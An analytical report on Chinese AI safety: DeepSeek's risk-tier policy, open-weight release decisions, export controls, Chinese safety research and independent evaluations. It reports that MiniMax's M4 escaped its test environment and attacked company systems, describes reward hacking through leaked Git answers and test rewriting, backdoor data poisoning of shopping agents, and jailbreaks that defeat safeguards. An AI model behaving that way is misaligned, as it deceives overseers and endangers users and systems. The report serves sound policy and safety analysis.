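DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits for the tiers or the safety margin. China's launch tests for chatbots have pass marks, but DeepSeek's committee has no comparable threshold for how much help with a nerve agent is too much. Some flexibility is sensible while the tests are still poor, but it also gives the company a lot of freedom, because the tier can depend on which test the company picks.

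A model's risk level can depend on which test result is used, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows. By Z.ai's own figures, it was slightly better than two leading American models at finding software flaws and worse than both at exploiting them. Under DeepSeek's rules, a committee could have rated it L3 for finding flaws or L2 for exploiting them, with very different consequences for the weights. It would be cautious to use the most dangerous result in each area, but outsiders would need to see all of the results to check that a company had done so.

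DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for its most capable models, and ChinaTechNews points out that European organisations may therefore still have to test the weights themselves. DeepSeek has good reason to keep some details private, since a precise account of how a model helps with a pathogen would be useful to people who want to do harm. But it could publish the red line, the type of test and the size of the margin without revealing that information.

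DeepSeek has separated the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to pressure a tester. But the committee has a similar problem, because its members include managers, product staff and operations staff, who all work for a company that wants to launch its models. Outside experts take part only by invitation. If an invited expert could publish a dissent, outsiders would have more reason to trust the committee's approval.

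Nobody yet knows how the policy works in practice, because DeepSeek only published it in December 2026. 程 doubts that DeepSeek will keep running the tests without safeguards, and that anyone can quantify the safety margin. 刘 asks what will happen when safety and commercial interests conflict. The model card for DeepSeek's next flagship will be the first chance to check. If it names the tier in each area and explains any L2 or L3 decision, readers will at least know what the company decided. DeepSeek could technically meet part of its promise with a single sentence saying that the model passed, but readers would learn very little from it.

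### What companies have done so far

Z.ai delayed a release for safety reasons before DeepSeek had a public policy. It introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It released the weights on 28 August, later than the date it had announced, according to KIberblick.

In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. The researcher saw this one as a sign that Chinese companies were managing the risks of open weights in a more sophisticated way.

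Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and it does not seem to have been enough. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards at least 64% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but others can easily check the finding because anyone can download the model.

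The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, lists Z.ai's own licence instead of the usual MIT one. A custom licence can give a developer some legal power over companies that host its model, but none over anonymous users. Z.ai showed that it would accept a delay and some embarrassment for safety. The delay would have been more convincing if the company had said in advance what result would have made it keep the weights private permanently.

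Moonshot, by contrast, is not known to have held Kimi K3 back for testing. It unveiled the model on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. The 11-day gap was normal for a launch. According to Tech Policy Press, British and American government testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or carry out offensive cyber operations.

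By December, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly announced new restrictions to curb misuse. Ma, writing in the state-run Global Times, does not describe the restrictions. If Moonshot applies its restrictions only on its own servers, they will not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people downloaded in July.

MiniMax staged the release of M4 more cautiously. It launched the model, which it places at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models, on the same day that DeepSeek published its policy. MiniMax offered access through its own servers at once but said it would publish the weights only after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hoped to finish within weeks, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*. It also reduced some of the public version's hacking abilities. A separate Cyber edition will go only to approved security research institutions, which Ma describes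 as a limited set of domestic institutions.

MiniMax had clear reasons for this. It said that during testing M4 had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly reported breaks, found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software, and combined flaws to escape its test environment. M4 also attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure, and the company had to strengthen its defences. Few developers would publish that about a model they are trying to sell, although doing so also advertises how capable the model is.

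Offering the hosted version first lets a company find problems while it can still correct them, and gives defenders some time to fix their software. If MiniMax reduced the public model's hacking abilities only by training it to refuse, a downloader can probably undo the work. The restriction should hold up much better if the model never learned the relevant skills. The third-party evaluators should test this before the release by trying to restore the abilities with fine-tuning, as an attacker would.

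Under DeepSeek's rules, M4 would very likely be at least L2 for cyberattacks, because it seems to match or beat the best open-weight models at hacking. MiniMax's promise covers much of what L2 requires, namely testing before publication and a staged release. But the promise applies to only one model, so MiniMax could drop the procedure for the next one without breaking any rule.

Most decisions to keep a model closed have had little to do with safety. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own interface, probably to bring customers to its cloud business. With Qwen 3.8, it went back to publishing its largest models and, like Moonshot, sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host them. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted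 to publish everything and managers who cared more about selling access.

Zhipu, by contrast, had commercial reasons to release its weights. Its flagship model was closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded the leadership that free models could bring fame and then paying customers. The company's head of product, Li Zixuan, also said that Americans "just don't accept your API" when the seller is Chinese, so publishing the weights was its way into that market. A Chinese start-up therefore loses more by choosing to withhold weights than an American company, which never depended on open weights to win foreign customers.

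### What the government allows

The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing model weights, but so far it has mostly chosen not to. Graham Webster of Stanford reasoned in Tech Policy Press in August that officials can't have seen the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they let all three go ahead. That inference is fair for those three models, but officials may have tolerated the risk without measuring it.

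In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi called for encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and his next point was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Quoting only the first point makes official support for openness sound less conditional than it is. Webster notes that the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed.

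The practical reasons for openness are stronger than anything said in a speech. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, and publishing weights lets developers around the world improve their models for free. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the best domestic models. Cheung and Wang add that banks, government offices and the military can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and that no foreign provider can cut them off. Open weights are therefore both a security benefit and a security risk for Beijing.

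Chinese law bans some technology exports and requires a licence for others. Since 2020, the exports that need a licence have included some AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation, which complicated the sale of TikTok in the United States. Putting a model on a foreign website for anyone to download sends technology out of the country, so open-weight releases were bound to raise the question of whether export law covers them.

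Legal scholars had been preparing the ground. In May 2026, at a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control:

- developers would file basic, general-purpose open-source technology with the authorities;
- frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls;
- core technology affecting national security would in principle stay closed, or open only within strict limits.

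Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help people learn to make the components of chemical or biological weapons. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the public. In the Commerce Ministry's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

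Concordia AI expected open-weight releases to continue under the new export controls, which were in place by late October, and events since then support that view. In early December, MiniMax promised to release the weights of its new flagship, DeepSeek repeated its commitment to open weights, and TechNode reported that Alibaba had released the weights of a Qwen4 model. If the controls are later extended to the very best models, the sign will probably be that companies delay their flagships while continuing to publish smaller models.

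Export controls and safety rules can produce the same decision for different reasons. A ministry that wants to keep valuable technology from foreign competitors may block a harmless model because it is valuable, and allow the release of a dangerous one because it is commercially unimportant. The motives can also mix, as with MiniMax's Cyber edition, which is limited to approved domestic institutions. This keeps it from criminals, but also from the foreign defenders whose software M4 can break into.

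Neither the Chinese nor the US government has a settled public test for when a model is too dangerous for its weights to be published. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. It withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply.

Some Chinese experts told Webster that China can wait because American companies are likely to meet any extraordinary danger first. In that view, the American lead of roughly six months would give officials in Beijing time to see the trouble and block the next Chinese release. DeepSeek's L3 works similarly, becoming strict only when a model reaches the level of the frontier group.

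Waiting works well if the danger becomes clear quickly and publicly, but badly if an American company keeps an alarming finding confidential or a Chinese model gets ahead in one narrow skill, as in the biology example. It also fails if people downloaded models with the dangerous abilities months before the danger was recognized. Webster expects Beijing to act when it sees a risk that safeguards can't reduce and that outweighs the benefits, such as a proven case of AI helping to make a pathogen. Even then, he thinks officials might require safer training data or stronger refusals before banning open weights.

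## What safety research do Chinese labs carry out?

In China, most of the groups that publish research on safer training data, stronger refusals and tests that would warn officials of new dangers belong to universities. The companies that build the leading models publish less of this research, though some of their work never appears in a paper.

### How much research is there?

The best figures come from Concordia AI, which counts Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported nearly 15 papers a month in the six months before spring 2024. The numbers in the July 2026 edition are much higher, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

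| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from about April 2023 | 6 on average | 13 (list of October 2023) |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | 11 (list of May 2024) |
| June 2025 | About 36 | No figure |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 (list of July 2026) |

Monthly output almost quadrupled in two years. The last two rows each cover a single month, and either month may be unusual because researchers often post papers around conference deadlines, but the rise is too large for that to explain all of it. Chinese researchers probably write more papers about large models in general than they did in 2024, so safety's share may not have grown much.

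The number of key groups fell from 13 to 11 because Concordia AI had made its rule stricter, not because of a real decline. For the 2024 list, a group counted as "key" if at least one member had been among the last two or three authors on three or more frontier safety papers in the past year. Authors listed in those positions usually guide the research.

A professor with many students can easily meet this rule. An engineer who spends the year fixing a safety problem in a product and publishes nothing does not appear in the figures. The figures are therefore good for identifying who publishes, but they don't reliably measure how much safety work goes on inside a company.

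Concordia AI's count of safety papers also covered more than catastrophic risk. It included papers on watermarking, deepfake detection, jailbreaks and tests for whether a model seeks power. It left out work on military AI and on protecting model weights from theft. It also left out safety papers on smaller models, so the true total was more than 15 papers a month.

Concordia AI also tried to judge quality. Eight of the 11 groups in 2024 had a leading safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a top conference's best-paper award, or who ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. Concordia AI admits that these measures are incomplete and out of date. They show that good computer scientists had taken up safety research, which is encouraging, but an award for earlier work on another subject, such as translation, doesn't show that a researcher's new safety paper is sound.

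### Universities, state labs and companies

Twenty of the 28 groups on the 2026 list are at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten.

Chinese AI research in general has a similar pattern. Universities and public institutes are its backbone, while a few leading companies and new labs have concentrated influence, according to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). In the United States, corporate researchers are more widely involved. So the small number of company groups on Concordia AI's list does not by itself show that Chinese companies neglect safety in particular.

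Of the eight groups in the 2024 edition with prize-winning or highly cited leaders, only two belonged to companies, and both had American ties. One was Microsoft Research Asia, which is part of an American firm. The other was ByteDance's Responsible AI team. Concordia AI left ByteDance off its map of research groups because staff in the United States had done the relevant work.

Companies often publish safety work together with a university. Researchers at Tencent's WeChat worked with Peking University on attacks against AI agents. The company RealAI and a Tsinghua group tested whether altered images could mislead Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Such papers count towards a university group's total if a professor is the last author, so companies probably contribute somewhat more than the list of groups suggests.

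In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They run an AI safety community in China, and their courses attract employees of several labs. They also want to place their own staff in the labs, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage. Z.ai has reported more than ten technical staff in its Safety Center, and ByteDance was advertising for ten more researchers in October, so the estimate looks low for those two unless it leaves out product safety. Even if the true figure is two or three times as high, these are small teams for companies that release flagship models every few months.

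### Can a model break into a defended network?

Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench in 2025 to measure how well language models can carry out cyberattacks. The researchers thought earlier tests were too easy, because a typical test asks the model to break into one machine that is known to have a flaw. A real attacker does not know in advance which machine is vulnerable and usually has to get past some defences.

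PACEbench therefore makes its tasks harder in several ways. The model may face a network of several computers without being told which ones are vulnerable. It may have to chain exploits, for example by breaking into a public web server and using what it finds there to reach a database behind it. Some tasks protect the target with real security software, such as a web application firewall, which inspects incoming requests and blocks suspicious ones. The model has to carry out the whole attack and adjust when a step fails.

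The team tested seven frontier models. Some succeeded at simple tasks with a single flaw, but they did much worse on networks with several machines, and none got past the firewalls and similar defences, according to AI Safety in China. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

That conclusion was reasonable in late 2025, but the escape of MiniMax's M4 from its test environment showed that it is out of date. The method is still useful, because anyone can run the same tasks on a new model and see which stage it reaches. A developer could use the results to decide when to withhold weights. Success against real defences is much clearer evidence that a model is dangerous than a few extra points on a quiz about hacking.

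Failure on PACEbench is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than success. The model might fail because the researchers gave it poor tools or too few attempts, and a criminal with more patience could do better with the same model.

### How training can teach an agent to cheat

Developers train AI agents largely through reinforcement learning. They give a model a task, such as repairing a faulty program, in an artificial environment and use an automatic check to test whether it succeeded. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did in the successful ones. Training also reinforces any trick the model found for passing the check without doing the task, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

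Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, also develops language models called MiMo, and it published the training environments for MiMo v2.6. CMLKevin and Sun report that two-thirds of these environments leaked answers through their Git logs, which record the changes made to a program. If a log includes the original programmer's repair, a model can find it and copy it.

A model that does this in thousands of training tasks partly learns to search for an answer key, though its high scores may lead its developers to think it has become a better programmer. Given a real job with no answer key, it may look for another shortcut, such as rewriting the tests so that they pass. CMLKevin and Sun worry that such training also encourages other dangerous behaviour.

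Fixing a single environment is simple. Someone deletes the history and then tries to cheat, to see what else is exposed. Fixing a whole collection is tedious, and some Chinese labs get their environments from outside vendors. Employees told CMLKevin and Sun that their labs put too few people on the problem. Project leaders prefer senior researchers to work on making models more capable, and many people in the labs think slowing development is too great a sacrifice.

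The Git finding shows that MiMo had chances to cheat, but the two-thirds figure doesn't show how often it took them. To find out, someone would have to read records of the training runs. The figure also can't be applied to other companies, or used to rank Xiaomi below them, because outsiders could inspect Xiaomi's environments only after Xiaomi published them.

DeepSeek has taken its own measures against reward hacking in agents, a subject Concordia AI covered in October 2026. Reward hacking is one of the more promising frontier-safety topics for company researchers, because fixing it makes a company's product better as well as safer.

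### Hidden instructions and overlooked weaknesses

The Peking University and WeChat researchers studied another way training can go wrong, in which an attacker deliberately plants a backdoor. The attacker adds a few examples to the training data that link a trigger to an action. A shopping agent might always choose the attacker's brand when a customer asks for running shoes, but otherwise behave normally. The team tried several forms of this attack on agents that shop online or use software tools, and often succeeded.

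An ordinary safety test would probably miss the backdoor, because testers are unlikely to find the trigger by chance. Only someone with access to the training data can carry out the attack, but that person doesn't have to work for the developer, because developers buy data from vendors and download free datasets. University researchers demonstrated the problem more than two years before a CAC official called for regular testing for it in September 2026.

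Other papers examine side effects of making models stronger. In 2025, AI Safety in China covered one such paper on models that handle both images and text. The paper found that models that reason step by step were more vulnerable to unsafe requests and jailbreaks than models that do not. Most strong new models now reason this way, so a developer can't assume that a safety result for an older model still holds after an upgrade.

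### What researchers study, and what they neglect

Alignment was the most common topic in the 2024 count, and some of this work deals with models that may become too capable for people to check. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong worked on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a weaker model corrects the answers of a stronger one. People can examine the weaker model more easily, so if its corrections are good, the method gives them some control over the stronger one. It offers less assurance against deception, because the weaker model may catch a careless mistake but miss a falsehood that a much more capable model has deliberately hidden.

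In 2024, Concordia AI described Chinese attempts at this kind of oversight as preliminary. Its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that papers on "superalignment", or aligning systems that are more capable than people, appeared early the next year. Peking University then led a long paper on AI deception, and two people from Concordia AI contributed to it.

AI Safety in China reported that, later in 2025, Chinese researchers published work on measuring whether agents can copy themselves and on safer versions of the models biologists use to design proteins. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues heard that some safety institutions were paying more attention to loss of control, though the companies were not.

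*The State of AI Safety in China* counted fewer papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, than on any other topic in 2024. This was partly because it covered only papers on frontier models, and much Chinese work on interpretability used smaller ones.

One exception was a Peking University paper on whether language models keep track of what people believe. Psychologists study this with short stories, such as one in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf. Someone who understands the story knows that the keys are on the shelf but that Anna will look in the drawer, where she believes they are.

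The Peking University researchers looked for such beliefs in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They used a linear method, in which a researcher usually multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and checks whether the total is above a threshold. The researcher adjusts the weights using stories with known answers, then tests them on new stories. If such a simple calculation still gives the right answer, the model must be representing the belief in a fairly direct form.

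The team could read off beliefs in this way, and took this as a sign that language models have some ability to represent other people's minds. The hope for safety is that a similar method could show when a model believes one thing and writes another. This is still far from a lie detector, because a method that can read beliefs in a short story may not work on an agent that has spent three hours on a complicated task. A successful reading also doesn't prove that the model uses that information to produce its answer, so researchers usually need to alter the activations as well and see whether the answer changes.

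Chinese researchers still publish work on interpretability. One 2026 issue of AI Safety in China included papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the particular computations behind a model's behaviour, alongside work on agent security and AI for science. But no published figure shows whether interpretability's share of research has grown. Total output has almost quadrupled, so that share could have fallen even if there were a few more interpretability papers.

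Researchers choose topics partly based on what the state and their employers care about. In a November 2025 report, CAICT observed that Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks use similar methods but test different things. Foreign benchmarks focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese ones more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

The two can overlap, as in Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark, which tests for both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. The same lab's SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions on dangers including biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. OpenEval, from Tianjin University, tests for power-seeking and willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. CAICT's description is fair as an average, but these institutions do both kinds of work.

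Developers can use the same alignment techniques for safety or censorship. A method that reliably stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent can probably also stop it from discussing a banned subject. Foreign researchers who help improve such methods can't control how a Chinese developer uses them.

### Who pays for it?

Nobody has published a total for spending on AI safety research in China. University groups and state-backed labs presumably get most of their funding from the government, and companies pay for their own teams. By spring 2024, Chinese experts were discussing a minimum level of funding for safety research.

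Researchers outside these institutions have the hardest time. Nick Corvino, who wrote about them for the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026, said independent safety research had "basically no money", according to EconoTimes. He blamed limited philanthropy and a shortage of established full-time jobs.

Chinese philanthropy is fairly large, but little of it goes to research. Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the data firm Yishan estimate that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received donations worth about 151 billion yuan in 2023, more than three-quarters of it from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan (around $2 billion), just under a tenth of the total. The figures don't list AI safety separately, so they can't be used to check Corvino's description. Still, there is Chinese money for science that a safety group could in principle apply for.

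Chinese law makes it hard for foreign donors to fill the gap. Under the law on overseas NGOs, a foreign nonprofit may carry out or finance activities in China only if it registers an office there or runs a temporary project through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately. Corvino argues that the funding structure and the rules together favour work inside established institutions. A researcher who wants to criticise a large developer therefore has few places to do it from.

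Safety researchers can also earn money by selling tests to developers. DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI states that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and that the two agreed the fee in advance regardless of the outcome. These terms are sensible and address the pressure on a single report, but they don't remove the incentive to please a client who might hire the tester again. Selling tests also funds only the research that companies want to buy, and a developer is more likely to order an assessment of its next release than a three-year study of deception.

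CMLKevin and Sun are trying to start something between a charity and a business. They offer to help the labs identify faulty training environments, plan to publish reports on the faults, and have asked readers abroad for donations or investment.

### From papers to products

Agent security is a fairly clear case of research reaching a product. After the agent OpenClaw spread in China, researchers at CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability in it and supplied a patch, according to AI Safety in China. The Beijing AI Safety Institute built a tool to check OpenClaw's security.

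It was also an easy case, because the researchers were dealing with a specific flaw in software and did not have to persuade a company to retrain anything. Research on a model's behaviour is harder to put into practice, because a developer has to believe the result, adapt the method to a much larger model, and accept more computing time and perhaps worse performance. Ideas can spread more easily, as when DeepSeek took up the red-line categories of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

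ByteDance's work on unlearning, which aims to remove something a model has already learned, is an example with no visible link to a product. Ordinary training makes a model more likely to produce the text in its training data. In a common form of unlearning, researchers reverse this process to make the model less likely to produce selected text, such as instructions for making a poison. They also keep training it on ordinary material so that it doesn't lose its other abilities.

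The technique would be most valuable for open-weight models, but sometimes it only suppresses the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

A paper on unlearning by ByteDance's Responsible AI team made the Center for AI Safety's list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. Staff in the United States did the company's early safety research, while its Seed team builds the models. There is no known public evidence that ByteDance used the unlearning method in Doubao, its main chatbot, and outside researchers can't check because Doubao's weights are private.

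## How do Chinese models perform in independent safety tests?

Outsiders can download and examine most leading Chinese models, but they can't download Doubao. Chinese institutes, foreign governments, specialist firms and rival companies have all tested Chinese models. Their results on misuse are fairly consistent. The best Chinese models are less capable at dangerous tasks than the best American ones, but most of them have weaker safeguards than the Claude and GPT models. The results on loss of control are harder to interpret because models often detect that they are being tested.

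Testers usually separate what a model can do from what it will agree to do, as DeepSeek's policy also does. To test a model's safeguards, they ask it for forbidden help, first openly and then with jailbreaks. To test for loss of control, they put an agent in a situation where misbehaving would help it finish its work, such as when it is about to be shut down. Judging how dangerous a model is to release requires both measurements, because a mediocre model with poor safeguards can be more dangerous than a strong one that reliably refuses harmful requests.

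### CAICT's ratings

In its July 2025 evaluations, CAICT rated how 15 models performed as coding assistants. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two were from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI (2026).

| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| High risk | 2 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Controllable risk | 1 |

CAICT anonymised these results, as it usually does, but at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high, because eleven models got those ratings and DeepSeek and Zhipu supplied only six models between them. The ratings can't show whether Chinese coding models were riskier than American ones, because CAICT tested no American models.

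Later in 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank, presumably CAICT, found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, as AI Safety in China reported. Foreign critics say much the same about Chinese models, but this finding is hard to dismiss as foreign prejudice because it comes from a Chinese institution.

CAICT has also tested for content security and found, with Ant Group, that 6% of the reasoning produced by DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories. R1 shows users its reasoning before it answers, so a filter that checks only the answer would miss this. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to induce it. The seriousness of that increase depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 3% matters much less than one from 20% to 60%.

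Its report also described inputs, found by researchers at Peking University, that made R1 keep reasoning without ever reaching an answer. An attacker could use them to waste a provider's computing power.

AI Safety in China reports that CAICT's published results narrowed during 2025 to hallucination and the security of coding models. The expanded benchmark of February 2026 also covers agents and settings such as energy, finance and transport. In the first results of 2026, agents that run on a device rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For example, a phone assistant might decline to write a threatening message but agree to delete someone else's files. This is roughly what one would expect, since the industry's launch tests judge what a chatbot writes.

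CAICT then invited companies to register for a round of tests in June and July 2026, and planned to issue certificates and publish results afterwards. The round included tests of smartphones, agents and how far coding models can work by themselves.

### Chinese and Western models on the same tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, is more useful for international comparison. Version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) covers eight models from six Chinese developers and five from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but none from DeepSeek or the laboratory itself. In the first edition, in 2025, the laboratory found that no model crossed its red lines, though some were in the yellow zone.

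The new edition covers hacking, persuasion, deception, self-replication and AI research that gets out of human control. For hacking, the team expanded PACEbench to 32 practice environments and also used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and find hidden text. Models that reasoned better in general were also better at hacking. They could solve easy and medium exercises but consistently failed those that needed long planning. When a first attempt failed, they seldom worked out why and changed their approach.

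The newer reasoning models were much better than earlier ones at shifting opinions. But in the updated experiments, one language model tried to persuade another, so the results don't show how well either model would do with a person. The researchers also trained a model to be harder to manipulate, which cut the shift in its opinions by up to 62% without making it less capable.

The result on deception matters most for open-weight models. Fine-tuning a model on data with only 1–5% bad examples made it dishonest on unrelated subjects as well. A company that downloads a model and trains it further on carelessly chosen data could therefore accidentally make it less honest. The team also studied agents that save memories and build their own tools. Some picked up unsafe shortcuts over time, and written safety reminders gave only superficial protection.

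Liu and colleagues finished testing on 31 January 2026, so their findings on hacking predate GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the other strong models Chinese labs released later that year.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's monitoring platform repeats its tests as new models appear, so it is the best Chinese source on trends. It initially covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four risk areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

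Each model gets a capability score for its dangerous skills and a safety score for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks and answering honestly. The risk index combines the two, so it is high for a capable model with weak safeguards and lower if the model is less capable or better protected. A mediocre model that agrees to every harmful request can therefore get a worse index than a brilliant one that refuses nearly all of them. The index has no natural unit, so a 50% rise doesn't mean that a disaster is 50% more likely.

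*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises Concordia AI's first report, for the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 31% in hacking, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These figures do not describe the typical model, because a record cannot fall and one careless release is enough to raise it.

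The trends for individual model families are more informative. Chinese labs did not all move in the same direction. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models got riskier at first and then improved in hacking, biology and chemistry. GPT and Claude models had a consistently low risk index in all four areas. Risk rose most steeply in biology for Tencent's Hunyuan models and in loss of control for Grok models from xAI, an American company.

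In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of harmful requests and teach a model to refuse them, but nobody can list in advance every situation where an agent might exceed its instructions. Customers and regulators also notice a harmful answer more readily than a warning that an agent suppresses during a long task.

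Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in July. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Part of the increase may come from changes to the platform, so it is risky to treat the old and new figures as one trend.

### How well can they hack?

GLM-5.3 has the strongest published hacking results of any Chinese model so far, apart from those MiniMax has reported for its own M4. Irregular, an AI security firm, tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

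During the simulations, GLM-5.3 got into protected services, moved between computers and coordinated operations across several machines. Counting a scenario as complete after one success overstates the model's reliability, but it is a sensible way to measure danger because an attacker often needs to get in only once.

The table compares the main results for Chinese and American models in 2026.

| Tester | What the figures measure | Chinese model | American models |
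|---|---|---|---|
| British and American governments, July | Overall score on hacking tests | Kimi K3: 32.2% | Average of the top models: 76.2% |
| Anthropic, September | Attempts that produced a working attack on a software flaw | GLM-5.3: 12% | Mythos: 14% |
| Irregular, October | Multi-stage attacks completed | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |

GLM-5.3 looks almost equal to Mythos in Anthropic's test but far behind GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's, probably because the tasks differ. Writing an attack on one flaw is a much shorter job than taking over a network, where a model has to plan, recover from mistakes and keep track of what it has already tried. At the start of the year, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory had also found that both Chinese and Western models had difficulty with long tasks. The exact size of the gap in Irregular's test is unreliable because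 the two models were not given identical sets of tasks.

CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model released so far, around four months behind the leading American systems. That gap suggests how long people defending a hospital or a bank have to prepare before a new hacking ability appears in a model anyone can download.

In an assessment that DeepSeek commissioned, Concordia AI found that the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro could help users find and exploit flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model was less capable of dangerous tasks than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested.

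Biology was the other area where Concordia AI had real concerns about misuse. V4 Pro did better than human baselines on some biological tests. It could reduce the knowledge people need to work out why a laboratory procedure failed or to interpret DNA and protein sequences. American models have shown similar abilities. A year earlier, Concordia AI found that four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, outperformed human experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and that two, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, outperformed them at planning how to clone DNA. V4 Pro also had extensive knowledge of chemistry, but it was not the strongest model tested on hazardous compounds.

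### How strong are the safeguards?

Most developers had weak safeguards when Concordia AI first published results in 2025. The table gives the share of all tested models, Chinese and Western, that did well or badly.

| Test | What it measures | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% refused more than 80% of them | 35% refused fewer than half |
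| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry questions | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |

The two biology tests give different impressions of largely the same industry, so a company could publicize the more favorable result without saying anything false. On jailbreaks, only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 throughout. The Chinese, Google and xAI families each fell below that level at least once.

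FAR.AI, an American research group, found a similar divide among Western models in July 2026. It tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

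Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that FAR.AI ran a separate stress test and called the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek's V4 Pro brittle across high-risk areas. The two exercises don't show whether V4 Pro is better or worse protected than Grok or Gemini. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular gave it, and Anthropic judged its safeguards weak.

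Concordia AI found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April one. With guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. But when testers used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

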